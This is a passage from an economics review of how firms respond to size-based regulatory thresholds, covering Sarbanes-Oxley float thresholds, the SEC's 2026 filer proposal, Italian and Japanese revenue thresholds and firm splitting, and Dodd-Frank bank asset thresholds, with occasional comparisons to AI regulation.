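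Managers might also have kept their companies small to protect themselves, since better controls make it harder to divert money or hide mistakes. The published version reports no evidence of this. The remaining explanation is that they thought compliance would cost shareholders more than it was worth.

### Borrowing to stay below the line

Ewens, Xiao and Xu studied three float thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024). Companies below $25 million could file shorter reports until 2008, and companies below $75 million were exempt from the attestation and had longer to file. Since 2012, newly listed companies have been able to keep a set of exemptions while their float is below $700 million. In a 2022 draft, they compared companies just below each threshold with those just above it, in years when the rule applied and in years when it did not.

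When a rule applied, companies just below the threshold had more debt relative to their assets than companies just above. They also paid more to shareholders, and they released more bad news in the second quarter but not in the third. The two groups did not clearly differ in investment, total assets, profitability or insider ownership. The companies just below the threshold seem to have replaced shareholders' money with borrowed money without otherwise changing how they operated.

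Gao and colleagues had found less investment and fewer outside shares. The results may differ because the two teams compared different ranges of companies. A comparison limited to companies with floats near $75 million would leave out a company that cut investment when its float was $50 million. A comparison of broader groups would include that company, but it would also reflect any other reasons companies of different sizes had for investing differently. Neither design establishes how much real growth the exemption discouraged.

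If companies responded mainly by borrowing, the threshold reduced output relatively little. Borrowing would not keep a company under a revenue threshold, because it does not reduce sales.

A threshold can also encourage small companies to sell themselves to large buyers that already comply, but it can discourage exempt companies from merging with each other, since the combined company may end up above it. Chhaochharia, Otto and Vig (2011), cited by the SEC, found that the exemption reduced takeovers involving small companies. In this case, companies' reluctance to cross the threshold by merging seems to have outweighed their incentive to sell to a large buyer.

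### Two readings of the bunching at $75 million

Financial databases rarely record public float, so Dharmapala had a program collect it from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He applied the usual bunching method to floats between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million when fitting the curve. Before 2003, floats did not visibly cluster below $75 million. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, and there were 151 more than that, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came from 2003 to 2009.

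Dharmapala estimates that companies in the cluster had lowered their float by at most about $1.2 million, or 1.6% of the threshold. He concludes that the results cast some doubt on claims of a heavy regulatory burden, but warns that a small cluster can mean either that complying with the rule costs little or that holding down the float is expensive.

Ewens and colleagues see significant bunching at all three thresholds and put a price on it. Their model starts from the float z that a company would choose if there were no rule. Cutting the float to the threshold T means carrying more debt than is ideal, and the cost of doing so grows with the square of the gap. For the company on the border between cutting its float and complying, that cost equals the cost of the rule:

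k = A(z − T)²/z,

where k is the cost of the rule and A combines the interest rate, the cost of extra debt and the company's typical ratios of float and market value to assets. The researchers estimate z from the bunching, take the cost of debt from earlier research and solve for k. Because of the square, an error in z matters a great deal. With T at $75 million, raising the estimate of z from $80 million to $85 million makes the implied cost nearly four times as large.

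The draft extends the result from companies at the thresholds to the typical listed company by splitting compliance costs into fixed and variable parts. It estimates that the median company spends 0.3% of its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization on the disclosure rules tied to the $25 million threshold, 0.9% on the control rules at $75 million, and 2.1% on the mix of both at $700 million. It puts the present value of all these costs at 4.1% of the company's market capitalization.

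The two studies disagree less about the facts than this figure suggests. At the $75 million threshold, Ewens and colleagues used only 2003 to 2007 as the period with the rule, and Dharmapala found bunching in those years too. Their 4.1% estimate also covers more than the attestation requirement, since it includes the disclosure rules attached to the other thresholds. The studies mainly disagree about whether bunching can be used to estimate compliance costs in dollars. Dharmapala does not attempt a dollar estimate, because nobody observes what it costs a company to manage its float. Ewens and colleagues assume this equals the cost of the extra debt. If some companies stayed below the threshold more cheaply, by timing an announcement or reclassifying a shareholder, this method would overstate the regulatory burden.

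The cluster probably disappeared after 2009 because compliance became cheaper. The exemption became permanent in 2010, which should have made staying below $75 million more attractive. But a new auditing standard and new SEC guidance appeared in 2007, and SEC staff found in 2011 that compliance costs had fallen significantly afterwards. Ewens and colleagues also estimate that total regulatory costs rose in the first years after the act and later declined. A threshold can therefore cause substantial avoidance while a duty is new and auditors are still learning the work, but much less a few years later.

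Even Ewens and colleagues' larger estimate of the burden explains little of the fall in the number of listed companies. They studied 21,066 venture-backed firms, which are common candidates for listing. An average of 0.95% of these firms went public each year after 2000. In their simulation, removing Sarbanes-Oxley raises that rate to 0.96%, because many candidates were small enough to be exempt. Removing every regulatory cost they estimated raises it to 1.4%, which accounts for 7.4% of the decline since before 2000. Regulatory costs had no significant effect on whether listed companies went private, perhaps because they had already paid the start-up costs.

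### What investors lose without an attestation

An exempt company's shareholders save the fee but lose an outside check on its accounts. The SEC's staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' testing had exposed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. According to the SEC, exempt companies report ineffective controls more often than companies with an attestation, and the gap has persisted. Part of the gap would exist even without the exemption, because small, young and loss-making companies tend to have weaker controls. Other research links weak controls to corrected accounts, later fraud and less accurate forecasts by analysts.

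In a study that the SEC reviews, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) followed companies that had reported a weakness and later received a clean attestation. The return that investors demanded on their shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the announcement. On $75 million of shares, that is worth more than $1 million a year, several times the fee. But these companies had just shown that they had fixed a known problem, so the figure is not an estimate of what an average exempt company gives up.

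The SEC's 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue provided a more direct test. McCallen and colleagues (2024) found that far fewer of those companies obtained an attestation afterwards, but neither their controls nor their financial reporting got detectably worse, possibly because auditors must now consider a client's controls during an ordinary audit. The companies had also been through attestations before, so any decline might take longer to appear.

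Exempt companies can still buy an attestation, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. If it greatly reduced their cost of raising money, more of them would presumably pay for it. The SEC is cautious about this argument because managers may want less scrutiny than their shareholders do, and because companies have no reason to consider how the wider market benefits when investors can trust accounts in general.

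The evidence of harm is therefore older and mixed, and it comes mostly from companies much smaller than those the SEC now wants to exempt.

### The five-year on-ramp of 2012

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 based an exemption partly on time. It created a category of "emerging growth companies", which are exempt from the attestation for up to about five years after they first sell shares to the public. They can also go public with two years of audited accounts instead of three, and they disclose less about executive pay.

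The status ends early if the company outgrows any of three limits:

- annual revenue of $1.235 billion (originally $1 billion)
- more than $1 billion of ordinary debt securities issued within three years
- a public float of $700 million, once it has been reporting for a year

The five-year limit by itself gives a company no reason to stay small, because it expires whatever the company's size. The French time limit starts only when a firm reaches the threshold, and it resets if the firm shrinks. But American companies still have a reason to limit their size, because they lose the exemption early if their public float reaches $700 million. Ewens and colleagues found bunching below that threshold from 2012 to 2018 but none in earlier years, when the threshold mainly affected filing deadlines. Some companies evidently held down their float to keep an exemption that would have expired within a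 few years anyway.

The on-ramp may have brought some companies to the stock market. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) found that the number of companies going public partly recovered after the act. But Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) found that newly eligible companies had to sell their shares at a larger discount to the price at which trading began, perhaps because investors knew less about them. Most eligible companies still took the exemptions, so they must have expected to gain more than they lost. The SEC says that in its experience the on-ramp has generally not caused problems for investors.

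### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to merge most of these categories into two. Large accelerated filers would face all the duties, and every other listed company would get most of the relief now reserved for small or new ones, including the exemption from the attestation. As of the end of October 2026, the SEC had not adopted the plan.

| Test for a large accelerated filer | Current rule | Proposed rule |
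|---|---|---|
| Public float | $700 million | $2 billion |
| Share price used | One day | Average of ten trading days |
| Time above the line | One yearly measurement | Two yearly measurements in a row |
| Time as a reporting company | 12 months | 60 months |
| Share of companies covered | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Share of total public float covered | 98.8% | 93.5% |

The SEC chose $2 billion to restore roughly the coverage of 2005, when companies above $700 million held nearly 95% of the total float. Adjusting the $700 million threshold for consumer prices would have given $1.15 billion, while adjusting it for the rise in the S&P 500 would have given $3.85 billion. Because companies with enough revenue now need the attestation once their float reaches $75 million, the change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that currently need it.

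The two-year test is meant to stop companies from changing status because of a brief swing in their share price. Suppose a company that has been reporting for more than five years has a float of $1.9 billion in 2025 and $2.3 billion in 2026. It stays exempt for 2026 because only one of the two measurements is above the threshold. If its float is $2.5 billion in 2027, the full duties apply from its report for that year. If the float then drops to $1.9 billion in 2028, the duties still apply, and the company can regain the exemption in 2029 at the earliest. Companies would always have at least a year's warning, but investors would wait a year longer for full disclosure from a company that had outgrown the exemption.

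The same test makes avoidance easier in one respect. A company that starts out exempt can stay exempt indefinitely if its float is below $2 billion at one of every two yearly measurements. For example, its float could alternate between $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion. Averaging the share price over ten trading days makes it harder to get below the threshold with a single piece of bad news, but the SEC would still count outsiders' shares on one day, so a well-timed buyback would work.

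In the proposal's economic analysis, the SEC treats avoidance mainly as a problem for its forecasts. It notes that companies could start to bunch below $2 billion, in which case its figures would understate how many become exempt. It cites both Dharmapala and Ewens and colleagues, but doesn't estimate in that passage how many companies might bunch or how much growth they might forgo.

The incentive would probably be weak for most of them. Even if attestation cost a company of this size $1 million a year, that would be 0.05% of a $2 billion float, compared with 0.28% for a $210,000 bill at a $75 million float. But large accelerated filers also have to disclose more and file sooner, and the bunching at $700 million shows that fairly large companies sometimes respond to a threshold.

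A different objection to the five-year condition is that it applies regardless of a company's size. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan in its current form. He points to GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker spun off from General Electric. It has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and its auditor already attests to its controls. The proposal would make it exempt because it has not yet been reporting as a separate company for 60 months.

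The SEC estimates that the five-year condition lowers the share of companies covered from 20.7% to 19.2%, a difference of roughly 90 companies. Some of these are very large, and a corporate group could in effect get a new five-year period for a mature business by spinning it off. Georgiev recommends that companies already under the full duties remain subject to them, and that large spin-offs get a much shorter grace period.

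## Revenue thresholds in Italy and Japan

Revenue seems easier to manipulate than headcount. A business can postpone an invoice, leave a cash sale off the books or bill some customers through a second company, while an employee on the payroll is harder to hide. If that is right, revenue thresholds should produce more avoidance. Italy allows a fairly direct comparison, because one of its rules sets thresholds in revenue, assets and employees for the same duty. Japan's value-added tax provides evidence on a different response, in which owners split a business to keep each part below a revenue threshold.

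### The same duty measured three ways

An Italian limited company must appoint a board of statutory auditors, outside professionals who monitor its finances and legal compliance, if it exceeds any one of three limits for two years in a row: €4 million in assets, €4 million in revenue or 20 employees. In 2022, Miglino and Roma, economists at the Bank of Italy, measured bunching at these and the other main Italian thresholds. Their asset data cover 803,289 limited companies, while their revenue and headcount data also include sole traders and partnerships.

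To check for false alarms, they ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation at €5,000 intervals of revenue from €10,000 to €9 million and of assets from €100,000 to €5 million, and at every headcount from 5 to 1,000.

| What changes above the threshold | Threshold | Excess firms just below | Other points with less bunching | Yearly cost, share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax for sole traders ends | €65,000 revenue | 29% | 99.9% | 10.2% |
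| Simplified bookkeeping ends, services | €400,000 revenue | 3.7% | Over 80% | 5.1% |
| Simplified bookkeeping ends, other sectors | €700,000 revenue | 2.3% | Over 80% | 4.1% |
| Statutory auditors | €4 million revenue | 1.3% | 70% | 1.6% |
| Statutory auditors | €4 million assets | 8.6% | 99.8% | 1.9% |
| Statutory auditors | 20 employees | 13% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Stronger dismissal protections | 15 employees | 9% | Over 70% | 1.3% |
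| Fuller financial statements, first step | €175,000 assets | 1.7% | Not stated | 0.1% |
| Fuller financial statements, second step | €4.4 million assets | None | Not applicable | 0% |
| Fuller financial statements, both steps | €350,000 and €8.8 million revenue | None | Not applicable | 0% |

The 13% excess below 20 employees is larger than the 8.6% excess in assets, but in the placebo test about a quarter of the other headcounts had at least as much bunching. In the table, only the results for the flat tax and the asset threshold for auditors are clearly larger than chance would explain.

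The three auditor thresholds provide the best comparison of size measures, since they all trigger the same duty at a similar cost. Firms responded least to the revenue threshold. The percentages understate the gap between the revenue and asset responses, because the placebo test counts firms within 5% of a revenue threshold but within 10% of an asset threshold. Part of the gap may come from the data, because the revenue counts include sole traders and partnerships, to which the auditor rule does not apply.

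Companies of this size can probably adjust their assets more easily than their revenue. A company with €4.2 million in assets, including €300,000 in cash, can repay a €250,000 loan at the end of December and report €3.95 million without changing its operations. To reduce its revenue by the same amount, it would have to turn away customers, delay sales or falsify its books. American companies likewise borrowed or bought back shares to hold down their public float.

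The strong response at €65,000 therefore has more to do with the tax than with the use of revenue to measure size. Below that threshold, a sole trader paid 15% tax on a fixed share of revenue instead of the usual, higher taxes on income. Traders were watching the rules closely enough that a cluster was already forming near €85,000 in 2022, the year before the threshold moved there.

### Turning a cluster into a cost

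Miglino and Roma use the auditors' fees as a yardstick for every other rule. At the revenue threshold the fees average €18,298 a year, or 0.46% of revenue. Let c be the cost of a rule as a share of revenue, t the share that already goes to taxes (4.3%), and e the elasticity. Let x be how far above the threshold the borderline firm would have been without the rule, as a share of the threshold. That firm does equally well on either side when

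(1 − c/(1 − t))^(1+e) = (1 + e)/(1 + x) − e/(1 + x)^(1+1/e).

The amount of bunching gives x, after a correction for firms that don't react. With the auditors' fees as c, the equation gives an e of 0.01. At that value, losing the flat tax costs €3,838 a year, or 5.9% of revenue. The equation then implies that a borderline trader who would have taken in roughly €70,000 stopped at €65,000 instead.

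With e at 0.01, the model treats nearly all after-tax revenue as the owner's income. This is more accurate for a consultant than for a manufacturer, which has to pay for materials and staff out of its revenue.

A parallel calculation for headcount implies that a 1% rise in the cost of labor cuts employment by about 1.09%, while most studies find a cut of between 0.15% and 0.75%. The noisy cluster at 20 employees may therefore overstate how readily firms adjust their staff.

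The costs shown for auditors are essentially their fees, so they can't be used to test the method. The researchers also warn that companies can respond to the auditor rule through a different size measure or in a different year, which reduces the bunching at any single threshold. If the bunching measured for the auditor rule is too small for this reason, the estimated costs of the other rules are too high.

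### Why firms ignored some reporting duties

Companies showed almost no response to the rules on financial statements. Above the first threshold, a company must add detail such as notes to its accounts, and above the second, it loses further simplifications, such as being allowed to omit a cash-flow statement. The only visible cluster of companies, at €175,000 in assets, implies a cost of €96 a year.

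The simplest explanation is that the extra pages cost little once a company has proper accounts. They may also help the company borrow, since a bank can lend more confidently when it can see a company's finances. That would lower the net cost that bunching measures. By contrast, research that Miglino and Roma cite found that statutory auditors improved neither a company's access to credit nor its profits.

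The way the rule combines size measures could also hide a response. A company moves to fuller statements only after exceeding two of three thresholds, in revenue, assets and employees, for two years. Revenue therefore affects the outcome only for companies above exactly one of the other two thresholds, and the rest have no reason to hold it down. Under the auditor rule, companies already above one threshold similarly have no reason to stay below the others, but that rule still produced a clear cluster in assets.

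Other reporting duties do affect small firms. Italian businesses bunched below the threshold at which they lose simplified bookkeeping and must keep more accounting books and settle their value-added tax (VAT) monthly instead of quarterly. In Finland, *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (2016) attributes bunching below the VAT threshold to the cost of reporting, not to the tax rate. When Finland let small firms report yearly instead of monthly in 2010, and made VAT relief easier to claim, the bunching clearly shrank, according to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary from VATT, the country's institute for economic research. A monthly duty that requires new bookkeeping is a large burden for a business with a handful of staff, unlike a few more pages in an annual report.

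Italian firms also showed no sign of staying small to avoid duties other than paperwork. At 50 employees, they face a hiring quota for disabled workers, higher contributions to a wage fund in some industries and a report on gender equality every two years. Miglino and Roma found no excess of firms just below that threshold, whereas French tax returns show a well-known peak there.

### Lower sales or lower reported sales

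Some of the Italian bunching may be evasion, especially at €65,000, where the businesses are tiny and often have no employee who might notice.

Elsewhere, firms seem to have changed their actual sales, not just the sales they reported. VATT found no evidence that evasion, avoidance or splitting explained the Finnish bunching, and concluded that firms were selling less. *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when Pakistan doubled its VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees. Firms that the old threshold had held back increased their revenue by about 38% and their costs by about 21%, relative to other firms. Third-party reports indicated that these firms were doing more business, not just declaring more.

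These firms are also very small. Miglino and Roma left out Italy's largest revenue threshold, the €50 million limit for counting as a small or medium-sized company, because only 1% of firms are above it. Evasion and lost growth among sole traders are not a good guide to how a company with audited accounts and hundreds of millions in sales would respond to a threshold.

The auditor rule is more relevant to larger companies, and it includes a delay. A company with €4.3 million in assets one year can escape the duty by reporting €3.9 million the next. The delay did not prevent bunching, though Miglino and Roma had no version of the rule without a delay to compare it with. A grace period can also postpone avoidance until it ends. South Korea lets companies keep the benefits of small-firm status for three years after they outgrow it. Asia Business Daily's *10th Anniversary of the 2014 'Junggyeon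 Company Act'* describes a chip-equipment maker whose three years had run out. The company's chief executive was considering moving the overseas sales department into a separate company to regain small-firm status.

### Japanese groups that divided their businesses

Japan introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989. A firm normally owes the tax on its sales minus the tax it paid on its purchases. To save small firms from adding up their purchases, the government let those with sales of up to ¥500 million ($3.3 million) assume that purchases were a fixed share of sales, which was 80% in most industries. A firm using the 80% share owed 3% of the remaining 20% of its sales.

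A firm that bought less than this could keep some of the tax it had collected. If v is the true share of value added in its sales s, its yearly gain was

0.03 × s × (v − 0.20).

At ¥500 million in sales and a typical manufacturing share of 35%, the gain was ¥2.25 million, or about $15,000. A company lost the entire gain if its sales exceeded the threshold. A company with ¥1 billion in sales could collect the gain twice by splitting into two equal companies.

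In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2009) looked for such splits among listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries. In a 2006 draft, Onji compared the sizes of 13,760 companies in 1988 with those of 15,901 in 1990, adjusting for changes in industry, age, region and other traits. The share with sales between ¥400 million and ¥500 million was 8.7% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the share between ¥500 million and ¥1 billion was 5% lower. That higher range is roughly where splitting a company in two would bring both halves under the threshold. Onji made the same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when nothing changed at ¥500 million, and found no such shift.

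Unexpectedly, industries with more to gain from the scheme did not show a stronger shift, perhaps because their businesses were harder to divide.

Onji then examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. If groups were splitting companies to save tax, a larger share of their new subsidiaries should have been small. After the tax began, a new subsidiary was 7.3 percentage points more likely to have sales below the threshold than one founded before companies expected the reform. Onji attributes 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991 to the tax. The response came mainly from smaller groups and peaked within about a year and a half. It began fading before the government cut the threshold to ¥400 million in October 1991, probably because groups had split off the easiest parts first.

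Transport divisions seem to have been among the easiest to split off. S-Line, a trucking group, founded a subsidiary in November 1988 that shared an address, a telephone number and a chief representative with an existing subsidiary. Together the two had sales of ¥529 million, just over the threshold. The group added a third company in 1990 and merged it back in 1994, after the tax advantage had shrunk. Onji estimates that the three companies saved ¥14 million ($93,000) over three years. A company can split this way without giving up any trucks or customers, so the economic harm was modest. Across Japan, tax-motivated splitting accounted for about 3.4% of the revenue the government lost through VAT concessions to small businesses.

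Massenz (2025), in *Tax-Motivated Firm Splitting*, objects that Onji did not test splitting directly and that other forms of avoidance could explain the clustering. The subsidiary data partly address this objection, but they show only that a group founded a small company, not where that company's business came from.

Massenz used Dutch tax records linking companies to their owners. From 2009, Dutch companies paid 20% on profits up to €200,000 and 25.5% above that, so a second company could save its owner up to €11,000 a year. Massenz compared companies with earlier profits of €175,000 to €300,000 with somewhat less profitable ones. The number of companies per owner did not change at first, but rose by about 0.6% from 2012, when the government abolished a requirement to put €18,000 of capital into each new company. The owners' total assets and employment did not change, so they had reorganized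 their businesses only on paper.

### Counting affiliates together

Under an aggregation rule, three companies with the same owner and ¥400 million in sales each would count as one company with ¥1.2 billion, which is over a ¥500 million threshold. California's AI law aggregates developers' revenue in the same way.

A revenue threshold has to define which companies count together, and a narrow definition is easy to avoid. Japan counted a new company with its parent only if the parent had founded it with property instead of cash and related parties closely held its shares. Even then, a subsidiary classified in a different industry was counted separately in later years. Companies were usually founded with cash, so most groups could split without doing anything unusual. The law had no provision for sole proprietors.

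Broader rules depend either on common ownership or on how the businesses operate. The accounting firm RSM describes a US tax rule of the first kind, which adds together the receipts of businesses that have five or fewer owners in common, if those owners' combined stakes are large enough. Owners can stay below a fixed percentage by selling a slightly larger stake to an outsider. As an example of the second kind, Slovakia's tax authority can register linked companies as a single VAT group, and it gives substance precedence over legal form, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. A typical target is an owner who nears the VAT threshold and continues the same business through a new company. Rules of this kind are harder to evade, but officials have to investigate each case, and honest owners may be less sure how the rules apply to them.

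There is little direct evidence on how well mandatory aggregation works. The Dutch study comes closest, because Dutch groups can choose whether to be taxed as one company if the parent owns at least 95% of each subsidiary. After the 2009 tax change made separate filing more valuable, joint filing among the more exposed companies fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 56%. Some groups evidently chose to have their companies counted separately when it paid to do so, which a compulsory rule would have prevented.

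Evidence from Chile is less directly comparable. Agostini, Engel, Repetto and colleagues (2018), in *Using small businesses for individual tax planning*, found that high-income taxpayers were more likely to own several businesses under special small-firm tax regimes. When the government tightened one regime, individuals reported 10% to 15% less income from businesses in it, while their total taxable income rose by 4% to 7%.

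Australian states charge payroll tax on wages above a threshold, and have long grouped related businesses to stop owners from splitting them to avoid the tax, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. *Does payroll tax affect firm behaviour?*, an Australian Treasury paper by Ralston covering 2001 to 2015, found that firms generally did not bunch below the thresholds or hire contractors to avoid the tax. Grouping may have helped, but it cannot stop an independent firm from limiting its own payroll. The lack of bunching therefore suggests that most firms near the threshold had too little to gain from avoiding the tax.

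## Asset thresholds for US banks

Bank regulation is the closest economic parallel to AI safety rules. Many of its rules protect people outside the firm, since a failing bank can hurt its depositors, other banks and the businesses that borrow from it. The firms near its thresholds are also far larger than French manufacturers with 50 employees or Italian sole traders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion of total assets, which for a bank are mainly loans and securities.

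### Duties at $10 billion and $50 billion

A bank that passed $10 billion faced four main changes:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new federal agency, began to examine it.
- The fee it could charge shops for a debit card payment fell to at most 21 cents plus 0.05% of the payment, about half the previous average.
- It had to run a stress test every year, estimating its losses in a hypothetical recession, and publish the results.
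- It had to set up a risk committee with independent directors.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) ran its own stress tests on banks with assets above $50 billion. These banks also had to meet tougher requirements for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank can use to pay depositors. Each bank had to write a yearly "living will", a plan for winding itself up if it failed.

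*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) explains that each duty measured size differently. The stress test used average assets over four quarters, while the fee cap used assets at the end of the year. The Bureau generally took over only after a bank had been above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters, so a single quarter below that level delayed this. Groups could not avoid the thresholds by splitting into smaller banks, because the thresholds counted all the banks in a holding company together.

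### Holding back below $10 billion

Banks began to cluster just under the lower threshold soon after the act passed. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang of the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2016) tracked banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, quarter by quarter, for about five years before the act and five years after. The share of observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the act to 77% after it. There was no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion.

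They also counted how often a bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets then spent the next four quarters above the threshold. This happened in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the act and 16 of 217 (7%) afterwards. If those chances stayed constant from quarter to quarter, the average wait below the threshold would have doubled, from about 20 months to about 41. This is consistent with banks delaying the crossing but not giving up on it.

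Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study of market reactions to news, which implied that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. Banks a little below a threshold then increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates on commercial loans, which suggests that borrowers bore part of the cost.

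Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, dispute the effect on borrowers. They point out that the banks Bouwman and colleagues studied, with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets, slowed their lending compared with smaller banks but sped it up compared with larger ones. That study's loan data also covered only syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly and which come mostly from the largest banks. Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or loan rates. They found instead that banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly, bought fewer securities and earned a lower return on their assets.

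Evidence from a much lower threshold suggests that thresholds can reduce lending. The Community Reinvestment Act requires regulators to assess how well banks serve poorer neighborhoods, and a 1995 reform gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a different evaluation. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks clustered below this threshold and slowed their real estate and business lending. They also rejected more loan applications in poorer areas, and other banks did not make up the difference. The banks that stayed below the threshold were small local lenders, and their customers may have had fewer alternatives than those of a $10 billion bank.

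Slower growth is not necessarily a defect of a bank threshold, because size itself can be dangerous in banking. A government may feel compelled to rescue a very large bank. Morgan and Yang suggest that duties that increase with size might work like a progressive tax on size and do less damage than a fixed limit. They concede that nobody considers a $10 billion bank a threat to the whole system. This argument for slowing growth would apply to AI only where a developer's scale is itself dangerous, which is easier to argue when scale is measured by training compute than by revenue.

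### Buying another bank to cross

Some banks instead bought another bank and landed well above the threshold. Ballew and colleagues found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, then faster as they crossed it, mainly through acquisitions. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

Banks make these acquisitions to spread fixed costs over more assets. If crossing the threshold costs $10 million a year, that cost takes 6.3% of profit at a $10 billion bank that earns 1.6% on its assets, but 4.2% if an acquisition brings the bank to $15 billion at the same return. Nicoletti gave a similar explanation in an interview that Treasury News Network quotes, adding that a larger base of income-earning assets would reduce the effect on a bank's performance.

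These purchases could add to the risk that bank regulation is meant to reduce. Ballew and colleagues found that when banks sped up their growth by acquisition, they bought larger and riskier banks. The researchers' main estimates come from comparing banks of different sizes. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimates hardly changed but were no longer statistically significant.

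*What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026) tracks surviving banks from mid-2010 to the end of 2024. Of those that started below $10 billion in assets, 61 crossed that threshold.

| Banks below $10 billion in 2010 | Median yearly growth | Median yearly growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Crossed $10 billion but not $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
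| Crossed $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | about 7% |

Excluding mergers, most of the banks that crossed the threshold grew barely faster than those that stayed below it. The table can't show how many of the mergers happened because of the threshold, since banks also merge to enter new markets or replace retiring managers. The sample also leaves out smaller banks that sold themselves during the period. Even so, the 61 banks grew largely by acquiring competitors. Exempt companies near the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold, by contrast, had avoided mergers. The difference may be that a small listed company could stay exempt for years, while most banks near $10 billion were going to cross eventually.

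### Inferring the cost from avoidance

Alvero and colleagues used the clustering to estimate what the duties cost. In their model, a bank above the threshold loses a share τ of its profit. Let T be the threshold and S the size that the borderline bank would have chosen without the rule. That bank earns the same profit on either side when

τ = 1 − (T/S)(1 + ln(S/T)).

With T at $10 billion and S at about $11 billion, τ is roughly 0.4%. A bank would thus give up about a tenth of its assets to avoid losing less than half a percent of its profit. This is plausible in the model because a bank has to offer a higher interest rate on all its deposits to attract more, so its last billion dollars of deposits adds very little profit. If every dollar of assets earned the same profit, a 0.41% cost would deter only banks within about $41 million of the threshold.

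The data run from the third quarter of 2010 to the second quarter of 2018. A 2021 draft of the study used banks with $3 billion to $40 billion in assets to estimate the cost at the $10 billion threshold, and banks above $40 billion to estimate the added cost at the $50 billion threshold. The estimates were 0.41% of profit at $10 billion and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. At those rates, a $50 billion bank earning 1.6% on its assets would lose $4.16 million of its $800 million annual profit, and a $10 billion bank with the same return would lose about $656,000 a year.

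The method passed several checks. It found no cost at $10 billion or $50 billion before 2010, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no duties began. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost vanished at $50 billion.

Banks themselves reported much higher costs. Alvero and colleagues cite a survey by *Bank Director* magazine that implied costs of 9.9% of profit, and an estimate of 1.8% by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. Banks had a reason to exaggerate, since they were lobbying for relief. The researchers found no clear increase after the act when they compared spending on lawyers, auditors, data processing and staff at banks above and below $10 billion. But these spending figures leave out costs such as holding more capital, and the banks that would have faced the highest costs may have stayed below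 the threshold.

The 0.41% figure is probably too low. Morgan and Yang cite a study by Fed economists which found that the debit fee cap alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year, or an average of around $100 million for each of the roughly 100 banks that large. The biggest banks must have borne most of that cost, but $656,000 still looks small for a bank at the threshold that loses half its fee on each debit payment. If banks find it harder to shrink than the model assumes, the same clustering would imply a higher cost. The model also assumes that the cost is a constant share of profit, so a bank could not reduce that share by jumping far past the threshold, but the acquisitions suggest that much of the cost was fixed.

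The study's simulation of the whole industry bears on whether exemptions help challengers. In the simulation, the market share of banks above $50 billion rose slightly, even though they faced the strictest rules. Mid-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the upper threshold, and fewer small banks entered because they expected to face the rules later.

### From one main threshold to several

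There is no obvious size at which a bank becomes dangerous to the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that when banks are ranked by size, each differs only slightly from the next, and that even an international score built from 12 indicators has no clear cutoff. Critics of the $50 billion threshold objected that it treated a regional lender much like a bank with $800 billion in assets.

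Congress responded in May 2018 with the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Act raised the general threshold for the stricter duties from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, but let the Fed apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed and other regulators created four categories of large banks, which took effect in 2020. A bank's category depends mainly on its total assets, though large foreign operations or heavy reliance on short-term borrowing can move it into a stricter one.

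| Category | Total assets | Main duties added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed stress test every two years, liquidity requirements |
| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Fed stress test every year, the bank's own test every two years, an extra limit on borrowing, tighter liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion or more | The bank's own test every year, stricter liquidity rules, unrealized losses on some securities counted against capital |
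| I | US banks that regulators consider important to the global system | Extra capital and other loss-absorbing funds |

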